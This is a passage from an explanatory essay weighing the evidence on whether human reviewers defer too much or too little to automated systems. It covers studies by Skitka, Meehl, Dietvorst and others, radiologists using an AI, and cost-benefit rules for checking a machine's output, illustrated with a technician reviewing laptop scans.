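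However, deferring to the scan despite knowing about contrary evidence is not necessarily a mistake, because the scan may still be more likely to be right. To call the deference biased, we need an independent reason to think the other evidence was better, such as the experimenters' statement that the gauges were always accurate.

Another explanation is that people share responsibility with the machine, much as members of a group may each do less because they expect the others to act. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a recent trial with doctors, lists this diffusion of responsibility among the likely causes of uncritical acceptance. The evidence from pilots is mixed. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to check the automation against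 other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they reanalysed their data, and careful people may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check.

Asking reviewers whether they checked may not establish that they did, since the pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A technician who says he looked at the form before accepting the scan may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

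Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains over-reliance on automation mainly in terms of attention. When several tasks compete, people shift their attention from the one the machine is handling to the ones they must do themselves. If the machine is usually right, nothing bad happens, and they have no reason to shift it back. People can also look directly at a gauge without taking in what it shows. The review found that bias was more likely when an aid recommended a specific action than when it only helped with the analysis.

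Skitka's experiment only partly supports this account. If the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but those with the aid tracked no better than those without it and found the work just as difficult. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading a heart trace, so competing tasks are not necessary for it.

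In such single tasks, the machine's answer is often hard to check. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies and concluded that the demands of verification matter, as do expertise and knowledge of AI. Because they searched specifically for studies of automation bias and over-reliance, their review can help explain why people defer too much, but it can't show whether this is more common than deferring too little.

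### Doctors and wrong advice

Much of the evidence since then comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a clinician's judgement with an established diagnosis. A systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) collected studies of negative consultations, in which a clinician switches from a right answer to the system's wrong one. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the rates in the review ranged from 6 to 11 per cent. They also cite a pooled estimate, which they credit to Lyell and Coiera, that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. If this is a relative increase, doctors who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 unaided would misjudge about 25 after wrong advice.

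Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7 per cent in pathology, which falls within the earlier range, and they take this as a sign that the bias is fairly stable across specialties. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rate depends on both how often the system is wrong and how readily doctors defer to it. Doctors who defer readily to an excellent system could have the same 7 per cent rate as doctors who seldom defer to a poor one.

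Their results on time pressure could also reflect either bias or sound judgment, since a hurried reviewer who relies more on a machine is not necessarily making a mistake. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI's estimate to 1 for adopting it, participants' average reliance rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 when they had ten seconds per image. The time limit also raised the average error of their unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, while the AI's estimates stayed the same. If the AI were exactly as accurate as an unhurried participant, the best weight on its advice would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56 under the time limit. The true figure depends on how accurate the AI was.

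The way participants treated poor advice is better evidence of bias. They moved their estimates towards the AI's even when its figure was further from the truth than their own first estimate, although they moved less than when the advice was good. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, but this would also have led them to reject some good advice. Rosbach and colleagues write that participants seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right, and that automation bias did not appear to be the main bias.

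An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which made the product seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

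| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each drop comes from losing useful help. Still, unless the 12 images were unusually hard, radiologists working alone would probably not have misjudged four out of five of them. The first ten suggestions may have strengthened the effect, but reviewers often meet a new system in the same way, with a run of correct results before the first mistake.

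Language models raise a further worry because they can present a wrong answer fluently and confidently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional sources. One group's recommendations had no errors. For the other group, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six.

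Three assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group whose advice contained inserted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range from about 8 to 20. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. If the scores cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three where both had sound advice, the difference on the other three was about 28 points, twice the overall difference.

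The doctors did not have to use the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT. The trial therefore shows that training and free choice did not fully protect these doctors. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether they would have done better without it. If they would have scored 73 per cent unaided, the flawed advice did not lower their scores, although they missed the benefit of good advice.

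*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below what people achieved without AI.

It is less certain whether the same thing happens in clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers tested whether doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote recognisably different notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two groups' notes, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but weaker evidence about automation bias,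 because a doctor could accept an occasional wrong suggestion without changing the general character of their notes.

### When the machine confirms a person's own mistake

An automated system can also mislead people by confirming their errors. *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* gives the example of a pharmacist who fills a bottle with the wrong pills, which a camera system then misidentifies as the prescribed medicine. The system was meant to be a second check on her work, but the false match gives her a reason to stop looking for mistakes.

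To study such cases, the researchers had 35 university students match a reference image to one of five rotated versions. In each of 60 trials, a student chose an answer, saw the automated aid's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Final answers were worst when a student had first chosen wrongly and the aid confirmed the choice. These trials also reduced the students' trust in the aid the most, followed by trials in which the aid contradicted a student who was right.

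Part of the first result is unsurprising, since a student who starts with the wrong answer needs some reason to change it. A fairer comparison is with trials in which the student and the aid were both wrong but gave different answers. Those students did better in the end, presumably because the disagreement made some of them look again. To measure how much harm the reassurance did by itself, the researchers would still need a comparison with trials in which the student gave a wrong answer and the aid gave no prediction.

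False reassurance is common in office work, but neither negative consultations nor Schemmer and colleagues' two reliance ratios capture it. For example, a clerk types the wrong supplier code, the software checks it against an outdated list and shows a green tick, and the clerk moves on. No second record contradicts her entry, and only the original invoice shows the mistake.

### Better averages and new errors

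The main objection to the view that reviewers defer too much is that, in the same experiments, people often did better with a machine's help than without it, as the pathology staff did. In Skitka's report, the students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than those without it. However, the abstract of the 1999 article states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today took the experiment's results as grounds for alarm about cockpit design.

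| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events that the aid missed or got wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The middle row is the difference between the other two. It probably overstates the performance of the students without the aid, who seem to have received full marks for the six events with wrong instructions because they had no instructions to follow. Even so, the aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about 6 fewer on the others.

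Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails and how much harm each mistake does. If the students' habits stayed the same, the aid would improve the overall score until it failed on about one event in five. The calculation above counts every mistake equally, but if a mistake on the 12 events did more than 1.8 times as much harm as one on the other 88, the students would be better off without the aid. An inventory can have this problem if the scanner tends to fail on old and unusual machines, which may also be the most exposed to attack.

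*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) examines the trade-off with a mathematical model based on signal detection. In the model, trust is the gap between a person's threshold for cases that the aid has flagged and his threshold for the rest. When the gap is very small, the person does about as well as he would alone, and when it is very large, he does about as well as the aid would alone. Trusting a weak aid too much can therefore leave him worse off than he would be without it, while trusting it too little forgoes only the small benefit it offers. When the aid is much better than he is, too little trust is the worse mistake, because he will do worse than the aid would by itself.

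This explains how Skitka's students could follow so many wrong instructions and still do better overall than students without the aid. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, and the unaided students about 84. Deferring as much to an aid that handled only 60 correctly would have made students less accurate than working without one.

Even when average accuracy is good, the reviewer may be a poor safeguard against the aid's mistakes. A company deciding whether to buy a scanner should compare its inventory's accuracy with and without one, but a manager who already relies on a technician to catch the scanner's mistakes needs to know how many he catches. The students caught about a third of the aid's wrong instructions, even with accurate gauges on the same screen. If the technician does no better, about two thirds of the scanner's errors will stay in the inventory, and the manager will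 believe a person has checked it.

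## The view that reviewers override automated records too often

A technician who catches many of the scanner's mistakes can still make the inventory less accurate. Suppose the scanner is right about 950 laptops in 1,000 and he overrides 100 of its entries, 30 of which were wrong. He has caught 60 per cent of the mistakes, a far better rate than Skitka's students managed when their aid gave wrong instructions. But he has also replaced 70 right entries with wrong ones, so the inventory contains 90 errors instead of 50.

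People who think reviewers override automated records too often expect this wherever a machine is more accurate than the person checking it. Their evidence is older than the research on cockpits.

### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts about a person mentally, and in the statistical method, a formula combines them the same way every time. According to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Meehl reviewed 20 studies of matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. The same paper also cites a later analysis of 136 studies, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10 per cent on average. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl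 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5 per cent of those studies favoured the clinician.

The comparison covered only how to combine facts, and people may still be the best source of those facts. In one study of patients after shock therapy, a formula that used the psychiatric staff's rather vague impressions still clearly outperformed the staff's own predictions.

Critics objected that formulas describe groups, while every patient is unique. Gordon Allport, another psychologist, thought it was a fallacy to conclude that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then this delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. He may differ from the others, but someone who knows nothing else about him cannot tell whether that makes him more or less likely to reoffend, and so has no better figure than 80 per cent.

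Sometimes a person does know something relevant that a formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then override the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare.

The example leaves people a narrow role, which is to override a formula when they know a rare and decisive fact. The danger is that they will also override it for much weaker reasons. The technician's equivalent of a broken leg might be that he replaced the laptop's hard disk after the scan. A feeling that the design team usually keeps its machines up to date would be a much weaker reason.

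### Betting against a better forecaster

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would choose a formula over a less accurate human when they had no special knowledge that would justify choosing the human. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers who had to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. A statistical model made its predictions from the same details, so participants had no relevant information about the students that the model lacked.

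One group made 15 practice forecasts and, after each, saw their own forecast, the model's and the true result. A second group saw only how their own forecasts turned out, a third saw only the model's results, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next ten students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. They would earn a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

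Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform the human. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies, so participants who bet on the human gave up expected earnings, a dollar for every forecast that only the model got right.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who excuses his own bad choice of route but stops trusting a navigation system that makes the same choice. Overconfidence in one's own ability cannot fully explain this, because in one study 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, much as the technician chooses between a scan and a stranger's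 form.

The choice covered all ten forecasts, though, so nobody could accept the model's figure for nine students and override it for the tenth. The experiment is better evidence about which forecaster people would hire than about how they review single records. Participants also learned the true result after every practice forecast, whereas a technician seldom finds out whether a scan was right. And people who had never seen the model err were more willing to choose it, which suggests that they had no fixed dislike of machines. (Experiments that change only the label on a piece of advice have given mixed results.)

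### Radiologists with and without an AI

Unlike these participants, professionals often have information that a machine lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 radiologists, using the records of 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities. It used only the image, while radiologists usually also have a clinical history, with the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

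The researchers showed radiologists the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's estimates, the X-ray with the history, or all three. They used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, 15 with each set of information, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays with every set of information, and waited at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again.
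- 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then read them again with it.

For each abnormality, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories, clouding in the lungs and abnormalities in and around the heart. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had seen both the image and the history.

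The AI's estimates were closer to the specialists' than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists. When radiologists could see the AI's estimates, the average gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, so they were not ignoring them. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4 per cent longer. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

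Some of the benefit of the history may come from the choice of standard, because the specialists whose opinion counted as correct had read the history too. The AI was a specialised classifier from 2019, and the researchers doubt that the results would carry over to generative AI. Agarwal and colleagues first issued the paper in July 2023, in a working-paper series without peer review, and revised it most recently in August 2026.

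The researchers traced the wasted advice to how radiologists combined the AI's estimates with their own. Distrust is not an obvious explanation, because the researchers had told the radiologists how well the AI performed and shown them 50 examples of its output, and only 16 per cent thought it was inaccurate.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Their model works with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The radiologist's final estimate is

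final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds of own estimate)

A perfect reasoner would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only the evidence from the AI that her own reading didn't already include. In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own readings, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

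Suppose 20 patients in 100 have clouded lungs, and a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 16 of those 20 and of 16 of the other 80. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability of clouded lungs at 16 in 32, or 50 per cent. Now suppose an AI bases its estimate on the same shadow alone, and so also gives 50 per cent. Its estimate adds no information, so hers should stay at 50 per cent. If she treats it as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice. The AI's odds of 1 to 1 are four times the usual odds of 1 to 4, so she multiplies her own odds by four and gets 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

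If she gave the AI a weight of 0.26, she would stop at 59 per cent, a smaller mistake. She can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI has read the same shadow more accurately and puts the probability at 35 per cent. She should then lower her estimate from 50 per cent towards 35. But because 35 per cent is higher than the usual 20, she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate to about 55.

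Giving the AI too little weight makes a reviewer's estimate less accurate when the AI provides information she lacks. Suppose a reviewer finds nothing informative in the image and keeps her estimate at the usual 20 per cent, while the AI's estimate is 2 per cent. She should accept the 2 per cent, but with the estimated weights she would say about 13 per cent.

The radiologists' results follow this pattern. The AI improved their estimates when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and made them worse when its estimate was in the uncertain middle range. The researchers also sorted the readings by what would happen if someone treated the AI's estimate as fully independent evidence. In the table, error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, and the average error was 0.22 overall.

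| Effect of treating the AI's estimate as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares of the readings. A large benefit in a quarter of the readings offset smaller harm in the rest, which is how radiologists could give the AI too little weight overall and still let it mislead them in many cases.

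The figure of 0.26 on its own exaggerates the radiologists' reluctance to rely on the AI, because they should give less weight to advice based on an image they have also examined. In simple models of overlapping evidence, however, the less accurate source should be discounted more. The typical radiologist discounted the AI far more than her own judgment, although the AI was probably more accurate.

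*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a follow-up on fact-checking, suggests that people respond weakly to AI more because they are overconfident in their own information than because they have a low opinion of the AI. Someone who accepts that the scanner is right 95 per cent of the time may still override it too often if he thinks he is right 99 per cent of the time. Persuading him that the scanner is reliable would help little, since he already believes it.

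The radiology team also calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's estimate and how radiologists behaved in practice. If missing a diagnosis is very harmful, a radiologist should take part in about 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate, and the AI should decide the rest alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. The calculation therefore supports accepting the automated record in many cases but not in all, because radiologists did better than the AI when the AI was uncertain.

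### The same weight in every case

The radiologists' private information helped them. People with such information should depart far from the machine's answer when the information matters and hardly at all otherwise. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people do this. Their participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own figure with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

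Suppose the technician has to estimate how many laptops are outdated on each of two floors. On both floors the scanner's figure is 60 and his own is 40, and he answers 50. On the first floor his 40 was a guess and the true number is 60, so he has overridden the scanner too much. On the second floor he knows that a colleague updated 20 laptops after the scan, so the true number is 40 and he has overridden it too little. His weight of advice is 0.5 on both floors, so the average is also 0.5 and does not show that he was wrong by ten laptops in opposite directions.

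Much of the evidence for the two opposing views can be reconciled if people do not adjust to the strength of their own information. They will then look too deferential in experiments that give them decisive evidence and too stubborn in experiments that give them none. Skitka's students often followed the aid even when an accurate gauge contradicted it, which was close to decisive evidence that the aid was wrong. Dietvorst's participants knew nothing that the model did not, and many preferred their own forecasts.

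A recent experiment on pensions shows the same partial movement, but is harder to interpret. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension between eleven products. Each employee then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice. About 81 per cent revised it, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the advice, making about half of the suggested change. Overall, 37 per cent of the difference between the two portfolios appeared in people's final choices.

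People may have given the AI too little weight, but the right weight is unknown because the best portfolio depends on how much risk a person wants to bear. The AI used only information about the products, so each employee had a better idea of that preference. Participants who wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better in every respect directed less of their revision towards the advice, which suggests misplaced self-confidence. However, Choi and colleagues asked about this belief only after the decision, so some participants may have adopted it to justify what they had already done. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it does not test algorithm aversion.

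### When private information earns an override

The broken leg justifies overriding the formula because it is strong enough evidence to outweigh the prediction. A headache could also be private and count against the prediction, but it would be too weak to reverse it. A 90 per cent chance that the professor goes to the cinema means odds of 9 to 1 in favour. If people who stay at home are twice as likely to have a headache as people who go, his headache changes the odds to 9 to 2, and he will still probably go. If they are 200 times as likely to have a broken leg, his broken leg changes the odds to 9 to 200, or about a 4 per cent chance of going.

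These ratios have to describe people to whom the formula gives the same score. If the formula already accounts for how often the professor has been ill this month, it has partly allowed for his headache, and anyone who then adds the headache's full effect is making the radiologists' mistake in reverse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding point about AI advice, whose value depends on what it adds to what the person already knows.

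When a record has only two possible values and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding improves the inventory only if more than half of the overridden entries were wrong. If the scanner errs on one laptop in 20, the technician must therefore pick entries that are wrong more than ten times as often as average, and this gets harder as the scanner gets more accurate. The technician at the start of this section picked entries that were wrong six times as often as average, which took some skill, but he still made the inventory worse.

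When one kind of error is worse than the other, caution justifies some overrides that look excessive. If leaving an outdated laptop unpatched is 20 times as bad as a needless update, the technician should change "current" to "outdated" whenever the chance that it is outdated exceeds one in 21. He will be right to do this even though most of his overrides will be wrong. Judging by their own recommendations, the radiologists considered a missed abnormality about twice as bad as a false alarm, so they should recommend follow-up once the probability of an abnormality passes one third. A manager who counts only wrong overrides would mistake this caution for a bias against the machine.

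A reviewer can recognise a justified override by asking whether the automated result could already reflect the fact behind it. A scan could not reflect an update made after it ran, or the fact that two laptops exchanged names last week. Rereading the scan's output adds no new fact, however strong an impression it makes. The question is hard to answer if the reviewer doesn't know what information the machine uses. When Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which information the algorithm used, prediction error fell by 25 per cent. In a further experiment, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of what they alone knew, and error fell by 34 per cent.

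How the reviewer frames his task matters for a similar reason. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for what only they know, rather than for their own forecast. The paper proves in simplified models that the narrower question produces more accurate predictions because human judgement contains random error. For example, a technician who estimates only how many laptops on a floor his team has updated since the scan has less to get wrong than one who estimates the whole floor afresh.

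A private fact can still be false, as when the employee postponed the restart but reported that the update was finished. If the same kind of fact keeps coming up, the technician can test it by opening a sample of laptops whose form is newer than the scan and counting how often the form is right. If it usually is, the company can program the software to accept the newer form, and reviewers will no longer need to override the scan in these cases. True broken-leg cases are too rare to test this way, so the reviewer has to understand why the fact matters. For example, a man with his leg in plaster will probably stay at home whatever the formula predicts, because he can't easily walk.

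## The view that accepting without checking is often reasonable

A technician who is unsure whether to trust a scan or a form can usually find out which is right by opening the laptop. If he opened all 1,000 laptops, his inventory would be almost perfect, but he would get little else done. Some researchers therefore think that much of what others call automation bias or complacency is a sensible decision about where to spend effort.

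### What an ideal monitor would miss

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to how researchers diagnosed complacency. In a typical experiment, people watched an automated system while doing other tasks, and the experimenters took missed failures as a sign of complacency. But someone who divides his attention perfectly between several displays will still be looking elsewhere when some failures occur. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often an ideal monitor would look at the automated system and show that the person looked less often. *Complacency*, a web page by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

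*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard for judging how well people monitor automation. It models a flight simulation with one automated task among several, and assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. By this measure, people in earlier experiments monitored automation inefficiently when its reliability was constant and high. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

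In that model, the best way to divide attention does not depend on how reliable the automation is, but reliability matters a great deal for a technician who decides about one record at a time.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the probability that the entry he would otherwise accept is wrong, L the loss if a wrong entry stands, and c the cost of a check. If he accepts the entry, his expected loss is pL. If he checks, and the check always reveals the truth, he pays c and avoids the loss. He should therefore check when

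pL > c

When the scan and the form disagree, siding with the scan is wrong 32 per cent of the time. If opening a laptop costs £1 of his time, checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about £3.10. When there is no form, the scan is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so the threshold rises to £20. When the scan and the form agree, both are wrong for only one laptop in 172, so the threshold is £172.

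If an error costs £10 on average, the technician should open the 140 disputed laptops, which costs £140 and prevents £450 of losses. He should leave the other 860 alone, because opening them would cost £860 and prevent only £50 of losses. Five wrong entries will stay in his inventory. If someone later traces a problem to one of them, he will look careless, but he made the right decision with the information he had.

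Better information can also make checks unnecessary. If the technician in the earlier example used the dates on the two records to decide which to believe, he would be wrong in only 10 per cent of the disputes with a recent scan and 12.5 per cent of the others. A £1 check would then save money only if an error cost more than £10 in the first group or £8 in the second.

The rule assumes he has to enter something. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), which is about readers of AI-written papers, adds the option of ignoring a paper. For the technician, this would mean leaving the field blank. Suppose a right entry is worth £2, a wrong one costs £6, and a blank is worth nothing. If an entry has a 68 per cent chance of being right, accepting it loses 56 pence on average, while a £1 check gains 36 pence. A £2 check would lose 64 pence, so he should then leave the field blank.

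The rule also assumes that a check finds every error. If it finds only half of them, it prevents only half of the expected loss, and the threshold for a disputed laptop rises from about £3.10 to £6.20. But the rule leaves out what the technician learns about the scanner by checking. If he never opens a laptop, he will not notice if a software update doubles the scanner's error rate, so he has a reason to open a few even when each check costs more than it is expected to save.

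### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes too much effort. Earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. The researchers note that in many of those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone.

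In five experiments, a total of 731 people looked for the one true exit among four in a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in most of the experiments, was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the route it proposed highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

Highlighting the route made no detectable difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium-sized mazes, where the researchers had predicted that it would. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") were much harder to follow, and people who had them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, the researchers coloured the route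 blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

Some of this may not reflect a choice about effort. People who try hard to solve a large maze may fail and guess, and one random guess in four will match the AI's wrong exit. Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the difficulty the same and changing the reward. Its 114 participants solved large mazes for a bonus of one cent per right answer in one half and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. The AI was wrong on a quarter of these mazes. Compared with a perfect score, a person who accepted every suggestion lost an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the higher bonus but only a quarter of a cent at the lower one, which is hardly enough to justify tracing a route.

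These results show that people check more when checking takes less effort or is more rewarding. But someone can check more in response to a bonus and still check too little, so the results don't establish that people check the right amount.

### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a larger experiment on work closer to the technician's. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, but that the researchers had prepared themselves. Everyone saw the same ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and judged whether the figure was correct. The first three suggestions were all right for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. The researchers measured performance only on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

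Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work seems to have made people readier to accept a figure without making them less accurate overall.

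This fits the idea that people save effort, but they mostly saved the effort of reporting errors, since both groups had to read the same table to find them. The typing requirement's effect on accuracy also depends on how common errors are. If one suggestion in twenty had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the requirement would have improved accuracy, because needless corrections would have mattered much more than missed errors.

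Beck and colleagues also offered half of the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10 per cent. It had no meaningful effect, but this is weak evidence against the effort account because a typical worker could expect only 7.5 pence from it, or about a penny per table, on top of a fixed payment of £1.95. Many errors may also have been too difficult for extra effort to help. Workers caught 82 per cent of the figures with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31 per cent of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

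Two other results are harder to explain by effort. In one, workers who began with three wrong suggestions were no more careful afterwards than those who began with three right ones, although the checking rule gives them a reason to be. But nobody told the first group that their suggestions were wrong, so some may not have noticed.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after adjusting for time spent. All the workers had the same task and pay, so the effort of checking does not explain the difference. Those who favoured AI may have expected fewer errors, in which case accepting the figures was a reasonable response to a mistaken belief.

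But the researchers did not assign these attitudes, and something else about the enthusiasts may explain their results. The tables also favoured sceptics. A worker who rejected all seven suggestions without reading them would have scored 57 per cent, and one who accepted them all would have scored 43 per cent. If only one suggestion in twenty had been wrong, those scores would have been 5 and 95 per cent, so the sceptics' advantage might disappear with a more reliable machine.

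### Cheap checks and other people's losses

The effort account has the most difficulty explaining errors that people could have caught with almost no effort. Skitka's students often followed a wrong instruction when an accurate gauge was on the same screen, and Beck's workers missed 18 per cent of the figures with wrong digits, although the right figure was in the table in front of them. A defender could reply that attention also takes effort. The students were busy with a joystick, and the workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. This is plausible, but if we explain every missed error by mental effort that nobody measured, no observation could count against the account.

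Another difficulty is that the person who makes the effort is often not the one who suffers the loss. Suppose a wrong entry costs the company £200, and the scanner is wrong about one laptop in 20. The company loses £10 on average for each unchecked entry, so it wants the technician to make a check that takes £1 worth of his effort. But if a wrong entry only earns him a reprimand, which he would pay £5 to avoid, checking saves him 25 pence on average. That is less than the £1 of effort, so it is reasonable for him to accept the entry even though his employer loses money. He is complacent by the definition we have used, since the harm warrants more checks, but training him to pay attention would not address the cause.

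RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching*, an opinion piece, describes companies where the operations team handles alerts and the risk team bears the losses. Staff notice false alarms and fix them, but a case that the system misses produces no alert. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a superficial review of AI-written code becomes rational even for someone who intends to be careful. Conversely, a reviewer whose manager blames him for every error but never asks how long he takes may check far too much.

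Reviewers may also copy each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports a computer simulation in which people could see whether others had verified an AI's output. More people stopped checking when unverified use was visible, and nearly everyone checked when verification was highly visible. Because accepting a wrong output is not always a bad decision, the simulation measured harm by regret, usually defined as the extra loss compared with the best available choice. In one test, making checks easier did not reduce regret. The simulated people followed simplified rules, but the results suggest that a team's habits can matter as well as the effort checking takes each member.

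### When errors are rare

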